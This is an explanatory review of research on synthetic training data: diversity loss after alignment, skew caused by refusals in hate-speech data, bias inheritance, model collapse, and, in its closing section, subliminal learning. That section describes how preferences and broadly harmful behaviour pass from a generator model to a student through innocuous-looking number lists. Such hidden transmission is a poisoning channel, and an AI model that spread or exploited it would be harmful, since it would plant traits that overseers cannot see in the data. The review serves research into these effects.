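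Diversity can also fall before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked diversity in Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from each training stage. One version lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two reasoning models. The instruct version started from that narrowed model but was trained on examples from more sources. After that training, its diversity was 38% below the base model's, and it fell a further 23 percentage points during preference training. A student model may therefore become repetitive simply because its synthetic data came from too few generators.

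### BARE: base-model drafts, instruct-model edits

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Each model saw three examples and wrote 500 posts for online discussion groups, choosing the topics itself. The base model covered 19 of the 20 topics in the real dataset, missing only a general religion group. The instruct model covered far fewer, either 14 according to the paper's text or 12 (60%) according to the chart's caption.

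In a sample of 500 independent posts, a model that covered 20 topics evenly would write about 25 posts on each and almost never miss one. If a topic is absent from the sample, the model probably writes about it less than 0.6% of the time. A few hundred more posts are therefore unlikely to fill the gap, and the developer would do better to request the topic by name.

The base model's texts were also less similar to one another on three of four tasks. For maths problems, their average similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.42 for the instruct model's texts. The exception was a programming task, where the base model copied phrases from the examples in its prompt.

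The base model's main weakness was quality. GPT-4o was given each synthetic maths problem alongside three real ones and had to pick out the poor one. It failed to pick the synthetic problem 51% of the time when the instruct model had written it, and 44% of the time when the base model had. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time. In one printed example, the base model wrote a reasonable problem but answered it wrongly.

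In BARE (Base-Refine), the base model drafts each example, and the instruct model then edits the drafts one at a time, correcting errors and clearing up ambiguities without changing the theme. Editing raised the 44% to 54% and left the average similarity almost unchanged.

The table gives the students' scores when the 70B models wrote the data. The email score is an F1 on a 100-point scale, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

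| Task | Before training | Instruct data | Base data | Base drafts with instruct edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics | – | 30 | 29 | 49 |
| Spam emails | – | 84.8 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| School maths | 21.8 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 53 | 73 | 73 | 79 |
| Wikipedia questions | 33 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| Program outputs | 18.6 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the improvement as almost uniform across their experiments, but with these two models the combination beat instruct data on only three of the six tasks. The newsgroup result is the most striking. Topic coverage alone can't explain it, because the unedited base data covered nearly every topic and the student trained on it still scored only 29%. The student seems to have needed both the variety and the corrections.

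The maths gains depended on the editor as well as the drafts. With the instruct model as the editor, the student scored 25.4% on instruct drafts and 29.8% on base drafts. With GPT-4o as the editor, the scores were 30.8% and 35.8%. Base drafts therefore added four or five points, and the stronger editor added five or six. The paper's headline gain of 101% compares 35.8% with 17.8% for instruct data. Elsewhere, the paper gives the instruct score as 22.4%, which would reduce the gain to 60%.

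### Lost viewpoints or fewer wrong answers?

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, March 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times. The base model's ten answers to a question formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the instruct model's formed 3.58. All ten of the instruct model's answers fell into one cluster for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

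These figures partly reflect how Liu counted clusters. The program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters, so it compared wording rather than meaning. Answers were limited to 40 tokens, and when Liu raised the limit to 200 on 50 of the questions, the instruct model's average rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. The paper's sensitivity check is also puzzling, because a stricter rule for grouping answers should leave fewer questions with a single cluster, but Liu reports more.

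The loss also depends on how developers train the model. Instruct models from the Llama and Mistral families averaged 7.27 and 7.87 clusters on the same questions. One Llama-based model, Tulu 3, scored 9.31 after all its training, almost the same as its base model's 9.46.

For a factual question, fewer clusters may be an improvement. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten of the instruct model's answers meant that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. Ten answers with different meanings would probably have included false ones.

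Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects by measuring diversity among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On short programming problems, 38% of the loss in diversity remained among correct answers, so most of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% remained, so most of the lost variety was among acceptable answers.

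This method needs an answer key, which questions about values don't have. On PRISM, which includes conversations about contested topics, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers still tended to contradict one another, while the instruct version's answers no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions came from different viewpoints or from incoherence.

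They also found that varied wording can hide repeated ideas. For stories by the reasoning version, a measure of unique word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An LLM judge still preferred the aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

#### Counting only usable output

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among useless outputs has little value. For programs, one of their measures is

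effective diversity = number of different working programs / number of programs generated

Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted as working if it ran without errors, and as different if it gave different outputs on the same inputs. By this standard, preference-trained models were more diverse than base models because they wrote many more working programs, even though their working programs repeated each other more than those of models without preference training. The result was similar for stories, where an LLM judge decided what counted as good and different.

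This comparison gives every model the same number of attempts. A developer with a cheap base model can generate ten times as many examples and discard the bad ones, and might then find more usable ideas than the instruct model would ever produce. This filtering works for programs, which can be tested by running them, but no such test can show whether an unusual sentence about an Ostranian wedding describes a rare custom or is a mistake.

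The most varied dataset is not necessarily the most realistic. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models produce output that is more varied than the data they should imitate. In Ziaei's survey simulations, a Llama model's answers varied too much before instruction training and too little afterwards.

### Reviews that are too good

A text can also be unrealistic because it is too polished. *EPSVEC* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) compared real film reviews with reviews written by the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The instruct model used far fewer different three-word openings than people did, and the share of new openings fell quickly as it wrote more reviews. An LLM judge still rated its reviews above the real ones.

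The team then trained a classifier on real reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones. It was almost always right about the instruct model's reviews but much less accurate on real ones. Human reviewers often mix praise and complaint, whereas the instruct model's reviews were plainly positive or negative.

An aligned model's review nearly always matches its label, which a base model can't guarantee. But a student model trained only on clear cases never sees mixed reviews, such as one that praises the acting but complains about the plot. Selecting examples with an LLM judge could make this worse if the judge prefers clear cases. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar preference with emails, where GPT-4o passed over the instruct model's synthetic email 85% of the time, more often than chance. They suggest that it mistook unusual real emails for poor ones.

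### Would several generators, or better prompts, restore variety?

Using several aligned models may add less diversity than developers expect. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

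Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures make the sameness look greater than it is. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have very low similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

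They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so human answers might be just as repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Neither study compared aligned models with their base versions, so the results don't show how much of the sameness comes from alignment.

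Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt, including one that asked for the work of a poet known for startling images. All five made the embeddings more varied. Among answers that a model could classify, the strongest rewording cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

In verbalized sampling, the developer asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws from that list. Liu cites a finding that this recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. But asking for many answers at once may work just as well. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 at once, and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that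 requesting several emails in one response cut the average similarity between GPT-4o's emails from 0.57 to 0.36, close to the base model's 0.35.

A large dataset needs thousands of separate requests, and a model can repeat itself from one request to the next because it has no access to its earlier output. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports eliminating this repetition with GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 by combining several methods, none of which was enough alone. The tests covered exam questions, writing prompts and packaging ideas, but not cultural data.

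### Data for hate-speech and toxicity detectors

Alignment affects training data more directly when the data must contain abuse, as in CultureManager's hate-speech tasks. An aligned model may refuse the request or write something milder, and either can distort the dataset.

Suppose a developer requests 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts about each of two groups. The generator refuses 10% of the hateful requests about one group and 60% of those about the other. In the resulting dataset, 47% of the posts about the first group are hateful, but only 29% of those about the second. A detector could learn that posts about the second group are usually harmless and miss real abuse. If the generator instead softens hateful posts into mild criticism, and the developer labels every post according to the request, the detector learns to flag mild criticism as hateful.

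*ToxiLab* (2024) reported some of these problems in models that are now old. One small Llama 2 model produced valid examples at least 65% of the time for political content, but no more than 10% for hate speech. Refusals left gaps in the data, and the generated examples were often repetitive and blunt, with little of the indirect abuse that is hard for detectors to recognise.

Later work shows that models that don't refuse can still write worse training data than people do. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had such models write toxic versions of neutral sentences, then used the pairs to train a student model to make toxic text neutral. The student scored 0.481 on a combined measure of civility, preserved meaning and fluency when people had written the toxic sentences, and between 0.428 and 0.459 when a model had.

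Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 different insults, while the synthetic versions of the same sentences each contained between 293 and 367. One generator used its most common swear word more than 15,000 times, compared with about 6,000 for the most common one in the human data. But the number of different insults doesn't fully explain the scores, because the dataset with 293 produced a better student model than one with 342. Overuse of a few words, or a lack of indirect abuse, may matter more.

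*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual safety classifier, warns that synthetic moderation data is often too grammatical and too explicit, so a classifier trained on it learns to recognise generated text instead of harmful content. Its developers therefore give harmful and harmless examples the same realistic style, so that style does not predict the label.

Newer synthetic datasets are more varied, but how much more depends on the measure. *PersonaHate* (2026), whose prompts vary the supposed author, was more diverse than an older synthetic dataset for 32 of 34 target groups. In equal samples of 5,000 texts, it had almost twice as many different words. Its texts were also about 60% longer, judging by the published ratios, which would increase the number of different words anyway. The share of three-word sequences that were unique was only slightly higher, at 67.7% compared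 with 65.7%. Both datasets are synthetic, so the comparison doesn't show how closely either resembles real abuse.

Aligned models do much better when the task is to remove abuse. For *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) had nine open models politely rewrite real toxic posts in German, French, Spanish and Russian. In German, Spanish and Russian, where they could make the comparison, student models trained on 400 of these pairs did better than those trained on 400 human-written pairs. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) similarly found that models rewrote hate speech about as well as human annotators. In both projects, real people wrote the abuse and models wrote only the polite versions, so the data kept the variety of real insults.

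### Which model should write cultural data?

An instruct model is the safer choice when the format and label have to be right, or when nobody will read the examples. A base model gives developers less control and has not been trained to avoid abuse, so it may reproduce slurs and stereotypes from the web even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. But it is more likely to include less stereotypical cases, such as a couple who married by signing a form at the town hall.

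BARE's division of labour looks promising for cultural data, but its second step, editing, carries a risk that it doesn't carry for maths problems. Correcting a wrong sum improves the example, but a model trained mostly on text about village feasts may remove the town-hall wedding as if it were an error. Zhu and colleagues showed that editing preserved the average similarity of maths problems, but that measure wouldn't reveal the loss of a few rare customs. A developer could check by showing people from the country each draft beside its edited version and asking which changes removed a mistake and which removed something true.

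## Bias inheritance: fine-tuning on deliberately biased synthetic data

Whichever model writes the training data, its social biases can pass to the student and may grow stronger there. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, call this bias inheritance. To measure it, they mixed real examples with synthetic ones written from prompts meant to bring out bias. In most of their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both generator and student, so the model learned partly from its own output. (Miaomiao Li leads this team, while Cheng Li led the one that built CultureLLM.)

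Let D_o be the set of real examples, D_a the synthetic ones, and D the two together. The bias ratio is

γ = |D_a| / |D|

where the bars stand for the number of examples in a set. The gender experiments used 3,600 examples, so at γ = 20%, 720 are synthetic and 2,880 are real. Li and colleagues tried values of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

Despite its name, γ measures only how much of the data is synthetic. A set with 720 fair synthetic biographies has the same γ as one with 720 sexist ones. Because the total stays at 3,600, raising γ also removes real examples, leaving 1,800 at 50%. Some of the harm at high values could therefore come from having less real data. Training another student on only those 1,800 real examples would show how much of the harm comes from this loss.

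### Six kinds of bias

The prompts differ in three ways. A contextual prompt describes one person, while a contrastive prompt describes two and makes the model choose between them. A single bias involves one trait, such as gender, and an intersectional bias combines several, such as gender, age and culture. An explicit prompt states the trait, while an implicit one implies it through a name. These differences give six combinations rather than eight, because a name like João suggests both a gender and a culture, so implicit prompts are always intersectional.

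| Kind of bias | What the generator has to write |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of a person named João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are professors at the same university: a biography of the outstanding one |
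| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same choice between a woman of 20 from an Arabic background and a man of 40 from a Chinese one |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same choice between María and Wei |

For gender, there was also a neutral prompt, which asked for a biography of a professor and nothing more.

The cultural prompts work the same way but use survey questions. In the contextual version, the model answers as "a person influenced by Spanish culture". In the contrastive version, it has to say who agrees more that making their parents proud is a main goal in life, a person influenced by Spanish culture or one influenced by Arabic culture. It can also answer "both equally" or "neither".

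Li and colleagues call their real data unbiased, which is an overstatement. The biographies come from the web, with equal numbers of men and women in each of six professions, but people may still describe male and female nurses differently. The real survey data has one average answer per culture, as in CultureLLM, so it leaves out disagreement within each culture.

### Cultural tests and stories

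Li and colleagues evaluated the cultural student models on 16 public tests for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture, with 16,980 texts in total. They classed seven tests, including those for homophobia, misogyny and insults, as directly related to bias, and the other nine, on spam, hate speech, and offensive or vulgar language, as indirectly related.

Small amounts of synthetic data (10% or 20%) generally raised scores on the indirectly related tests. Scores on the directly related tests fell even at low values of γ and kept falling as γ rose. No change exceeded a few points of macro F1. Li and colleagues suggest that a little extra data helps the student generalise, but that training on stereotypes makes it worse at recognising them.

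This explanation depends on how they sorted the tests, and the Spanish ones seem to be in the wrong groups. Both indirectly related Spanish tests are about prejudice. One is for misogyny, and the other is for hatred of immigrants and women. The directly related ones are for insults and improper language in comments on news about immigration. Spanish is also the culture whose indirectly related scores improved even at γ = 50%. So in Spanish, synthetic data seems to have helped the student recognise prejudice against women, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The Chinese results rest on only two tests, one for spam and one for social bias.

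The students also wrote stories about characters with typical names from each culture, and a program measured the share of negative adjectives. In stories about characters with Arabic names, this share rose noticeably at γ = 20% and 50%. In stories with Spanish names, it fell at every value of γ. The evidence for the fall (p = 0.00000009) is much stronger than for the rise (p = 0.044). Counting adjectives is also a rough way to detect stereotypes. A story about an obedient Ostranian bride might contain no negative adjectives, while one about a poor but clever student would contain at least one.

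### Jobs and salaries

In the first gender task, the student had to identify a person's profession from a real biography. Adding synthetic data of any kind made it more accurate for men and less accurate for women. The gap narrowed, because the student had started out more accurate for women, at roughly 87% compared with 80% for men, and remained so throughout. Li and colleagues instead describe the result as a widening gap between a majority and a minority.

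The hiring and salary tasks follow *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a study of bias based on names. In the salary task, the student recommended a salary for each person in a set of real biographies. Training on synthetic data raised the recommended salaries for both sexes but raised men's more, so the pay gap widened for every kind of bias except contrastive implicit. The men and women had different biographies, so their careers could explain some of the original gap, but they can't explain why it grew after training.

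In the hiring task, the student chose among eight equally qualified candidates, a man and a woman from each of the four cultures, identified only by name. An unbiased student would choose each candidate 12.5% of the time. Training on synthetic data meant to introduce gender bias also shifted the student's choices between cultures. The student chose Spanish candidates more often, especially men, and Arabic candidates less often.

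The neutral prompt, which names no gender or culture, produced the largest disparities in hiring, so the student model can become more biased even without deliberately biased text.

### Five rounds of training

Li and colleagues then repeated the process for five rounds. In each round, they drew 3,600 real biographies and mixed in synthetic ones from the neutral prompt, with γ at 50%. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, by a few thousand dollars each. The student chose Arabic candidates less and less often. It seemed to choose Spanish ones more often, though this change narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

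After repeated training, accuracy at identifying professions fell by two or three points for both sexes, although it had risen for men in the single-round experiments. Training for five rounds on only real biographies would show how much of this decline comes from the repeated training itself.

#### Model collapse

The experiment resembles earlier work on model collapse, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

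Rare cases can vanish by chance alone. If a case has probability q and the generator writes M examples, the probability that none of them contains it is

(1 − q)^M

Suppose 1% of Ostranian couples marry at the town hall, and a perfectly calibrated generator writes 100 wedding stories. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that no story mentions a town hall. In that case, a model that learns about weddings only from those stories can't reproduce the custom, and the loss is permanent unless someone adds new data. The problem is worse with real models, which also have limited capacity and learn imperfectly.

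Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on its predecessor's output. The later models became clearly worse at predicting real text when their training data included none of the original text, but only slightly worse when it included a random 10% of it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, took this further. They trained small language models on children's stories and compared two ways of handling the data. If each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the models got steadily worse. If it was added to the earlier data, they did as well as before or better. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

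They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. With replacement, the error after n rounds is proportional to n. With accumulation, it is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After five rounds, the error is five times its original size with replacement and less than 1.5 times with accumulation. The reason is that each new batch makes up a smaller and smaller share of the accumulated data.

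Other researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. By contrast, *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that real data has a stabilising effect. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the disagreement to terminology, because they found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that catastrophic failure is unlikely as long as the training data still includes real data, but that models will lose rare cases, which often harms smaller groups.

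In one of the image experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model trained on accumulated pictures of faces still produced both men and women, but it seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses. A dataset could similarly lose Ostrania's town-hall weddings while keeping its village feasts.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that low randomness in the generator removes rare cases from its text. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting randomness to zero made models' summaries of scientific papers much less likely to overgeneralise. A developer could use low randomness to summarise sources and higher randomness to write training examples from the summaries.

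#### Does real data also limit bias?

The student became more biased even though half the data in each of the five rounds was real. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who measured how well models predicted text but did not test for social bias. A model can keep predicting most text well while its treatment of one group gets worse.

A simple calculation suggests what real data might do. Let b be a student's bias on some scale and r the bias it would learn from real data alone. Suppose that learning from its own output multiplies its bias by a, and that the two kinds of data contribute in proportion to their shares. Then

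new b = (1 − γ) × r + γ × a × old b

With r = 10, a = 1.2, γ = 50% and a starting bias of 10, the bias rises to 11.0, 11.6, 12.0, 12.2 and 12.3 over the first five rounds and never passes 12.5. With only synthetic data, it reaches 24.9 after five rounds and keeps growing. So real data could limit bias without preventing it from rising at first. Five rounds are too few to show whether the bias in the experiment was levelling off.

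### GPT-4o-mini and the alignment explanation

Li and colleagues repeated the single-round experiment with GPT-4o-mini, using 89,600 biographies from seven professions and replacing half of them with synthetic ones. This time, for every kind of bias, GPT-4o-mini chose men less often and women more often, and its recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women.

These changes narrowed the pay gap, because men's recommended salaries had been higher and stayed higher. But they increased the existing imbalance in hiring, where GPT-4o-mini chose men only about 15% to 25% of the time throughout.

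Li and colleagues suggest that alignment training caused this by making GPT-4o-mini more sensitive to gender bias and inclined to favour groups that have faced discrimination. They think training the model on its own output then strengthened that tendency.

Some evidence from other studies is consistent with this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compares models before and after instruction training. Before training, demographic traits had only small effects on the models' hiring decisions. Afterwards, the models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tests five models in a Japanese setting. GPT-4o had the strongest preference for women, and only Llama 3.3 70B had no significant preference.

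But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also been through alignment training, and its pay gap moved in favour of men. The pay gaps of four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters moved the same way, and these models also chose women less often after training on synthetic data. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning moved in favour of women. So alignment training in general can't explain the direction, though differences between companies' methods might. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) supports this possibility. It tested five reward models, which score answers during preference training, and found no shared direction of gender bias even though their training data partly overlapped.

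Another possible explanation is that training a model on its own output amplifies its existing preferences. This fits GPT-4o-mini's hiring choices but not its salary recommendations, because it initially recommended higher salaries for men and the gap shrank after training.

A proper test would use an open model family with both a base and an aligned version. Each version would write biographies from the same prompts, and the developer would then fine-tune each version on each set:

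| | Data from the base model | Data from the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base student | 1 | 2 |
| Aligned student | 3 | 4 |

If alignment affects the content of the data, students 2 and 4 should move further towards women than students 1 and 3. If it affects how a student responds to the data, students 3 and 4 should move further than students 1 and 2. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the test should compare the probabilities that a student assigns to each candidate's name instead of asking it to choose a candidate. The experiment can't use GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI has not released its base version. Olmo 3 would be a good choice because its base and aligned versions are both public.

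### Three explanations

Li and colleagues conjecture that bias inheritance comes from three kinds of "misalignment", meaning mismatches in the data, and they support this with examples.

One possible explanation is a mismatch in values. When Llama answered survey questions as a member of a culture, its answers matched the real data only about 35% to 60% of the time, and less often for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. This could help explain why stories about Arabic characters became more negative. It does less to explain why scores on the directly related tests fell for all four cultures.

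Given the neutral prompt, Llama also wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, even in software engineering. A lack of examples should therefore have reduced accuracy for men, but accuracy fell for women. Perhaps the synthetic biographies of women were more alike or more stereotyped than those of men.

The last mismatch is between the embeddings of real and synthetic text, which usually formed separate groups. But distance from real data is a poor measure of bias. A contrastive question about two people has a different format from an ordinary survey question, so its embedding would differ even if the answer were fair. Conversely, the contextual explicit examples had questions nearly identical to the real ones, so their embeddings were close to those of the real data even when the answers were wrong.

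### Three remedies

Each remedy responds to one of these mismatches, and none of them worked everywhere.

#### A warning in the text

The simplest mitigation is to put a warning such as "The following text may contain bias" before each synthetic example. Cohere's markers for place and question type improved scores on a stereotype test in a similar way. The warning worked best when student models identified professions. It helped less with hiring, where the only improvement was modest and came at γ = 5%, and it did little for most stories.

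A warning can help only if the model can identify which part of the text is biased. It may also draw attention to the wrong thing. Li and colleagues suggest that, with a small amount of contrastive data, a warning could make the student focus even more on the difference between men and women.

#### Masking

Another approach hides the words that identify a group. A program replaces "Arabic" or a person's name with a placeholder, and "he" or "she" with "they". This helped most at γ = 5% and with contrastive explicit data, where the biased comparison depends on a few obvious words.

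Masking was usually the weakest of the three for gender. It can remove context the student needs while leaving other clues in place. If a program hides the word "Ostranian" in a story about an obedient bride and her mother's silver bracelet, the student may still connect the story with Ostrania. Masking would also miss any traits that pass to a student without appearing in the text.

#### Matching the distributions

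The third remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

L_align = (E_real[φ(x, y)] − E_synthetic[φ(x, y)])²

Here φ(x, y) is the student's embedding of a question x and its answer y, and E is the average over a set. The square stands for the squared distance between the two averages, so the penalty is zero when they are the same.

This worked best for salaries and hiring, especially at lower values of γ. At γ = 50%, it could not fully undo the effects of some kinds of bias. It also did poorly on the contextual explicit cultural data, whose embeddings were already close to those of the real data.

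The formula has a more basic weakness: it compares only averages. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the real examples have values of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the synthetic ones are all 3. Both averages are 3, so the penalty is zero even though the synthetic data has no variety. A dataset in which every Ostranian gives the average answer could also receive no penalty. A penalty that also compared the spread of the two sets would detect this lack of variety.

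The student can also reduce the penalty by changing how it represents the examples while still learning the same things from them. The method requires access to the student's internal numbers, so a developer who fine-tunes a commercial model through an API usually can't use it.

With GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues tried only the warning and masking, this time to counter the shift against men. Both raised men's recommended salaries in nearly every case. Masking also led the model to choose more men, but a gap remained. The warning clearly affected hiring only for the neutral and contextual explicit prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that remedies applied during fine-tuning aren't enough for subtle biases, and that developers also need to generate the data more carefully.

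### Do prompted biases resemble ordinary synthetic data?

The contrastive explicit prompts, such as those asking a model to choose the more outstanding of a man and a woman, were among the most harmful. Few developers train on answers to such prompts, so results that include them probably overstate the risk from ordinary data.

The contextual prompts are much closer to normal practice. CulturePark and CAReDiO have models answer in the role of someone from a given culture, and many developers use such roles to make their data more varied. In the cultural experiments, even the real examples began with a sentence such as "You are a person influenced by Spanish culture". The simplest contextual examples therefore differed from the real ones only in the answer, which came from Llama instead of a survey. They test the effect of training on a model's mistaken guesses about a culture, and any developer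 who generates cultural data from a model's memory risks training on such guesses too.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used no biased prompts. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on about 28,000 real biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by following three real examples. They trained the model on these biographies and repeated this for five rounds. The later training data contained no complete real biographies.

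The table shows a gap score and the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions. The gap score is higher when the model recognises professions more reliably for one sex than for the other.

| Round | Gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gap, biographies from examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
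| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

In the first round, the gap grew while MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed it. Proskurina and colleagues call this fairness collapse. The later rounds are harder to interpret because a smaller gap can mean that a model has become worse for everyone. In the last column, the gap falls back almost to where it began, but the model ends up at the level of random guessing.

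Fine-tuning on real biographies also raised the gap, which was 10.3 before any fine-tuning, by nearly three points, about as much as the first round of synthetic ones. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted from an earlier copy of the model in each round, the gap from continued biographies jumped to 17.5 in the first round but was only 17.9 in the fifth. Steady growth may therefore depend on training the same model repeatedly.

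This study and the neutral-prompt results make it likely that ordinary synthetic data can increase bias. Neither shows how large the effect would be in a system like CultureManager, where a different, much larger model than the student writes the data from web pages. Li and colleagues left data from other models to future work. They also never raised γ above 50%, whereas CultureManager's students learn almost entirely from synthetic examples and have little real data to limit their biases.

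## Traits that pass to the student through faithful text

In the bias-inheritance experiments, a careful reader could have found many of the stereotypes in the synthetic text. A student can also acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

### The number experiment

The experimenter gives the generator a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. The generator then continues thousands of short lists of numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything else. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt. After training on the lists, it answers questions about its favourite animal. In the original experiment, students named owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did before this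 training.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a generator to behave in broadly harmful ways, and a student trained on its numbers picked up some of that behaviour. Skills can also pass to the student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a copy of itself that had learned this skill. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences about faces can pass to the student too, though the strength of the effect varied with the model and the preference.

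The generator and student usually have to share a starting model, and a theorem by Cloud and colleagues suggests why. Suppose the two models begin with the same weights, and training has changed the generator's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the table that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the output. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The part of this change that points towards the generator is proportional to

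Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the generator, whatever the input. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The theorem applies only to a single small training step and a generator whose weights have changed through training. Most of the experiments instead used a system prompt, which doesn't change the weights, so their results need further explanation.

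### How numbers can carry a preference

An early explanation was token entanglement, in which making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when another team left the entangled numbers out of the training, the preference still passed to students. That team traced the signal to the few positions where generators with different favourite animals would write different numbers.

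This shows where the signal is, but not how it produces a love of owls. Blank and colleagues' explanation uses a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They calculated

v = average of (activity with the animal prompt − activity with a neutral prompt)

Students acquired almost none of the preference when the researchers cancelled the vector v in the generator but kept the prompt, and did acquire it when the researchers replaced the prompt with v. Training produced a similar vector in the student, and reversing that part of the change removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, the preferences that passed to students were mostly those whose vector could change an untrained model's answers (the correlation in a Qwen model was 0.75).

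A steering vector affects both a model's answers about animals and its choice of numbers. The effect on numbers is specific to that model, which would explain why a different model learns little from those numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights of both generator and student strengthened the effect by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This gives the explanation some support, since the effect seems to depend on accidental features of the weights.

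The steering-vector account has the most direct evidence, but it is incomplete. Some of the preference remained after Blank and colleagues reversed the vector. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that in small models, the strength of the generator's own preference predicted the result about as well as steering did.

#### Does it happen only with LoRA?

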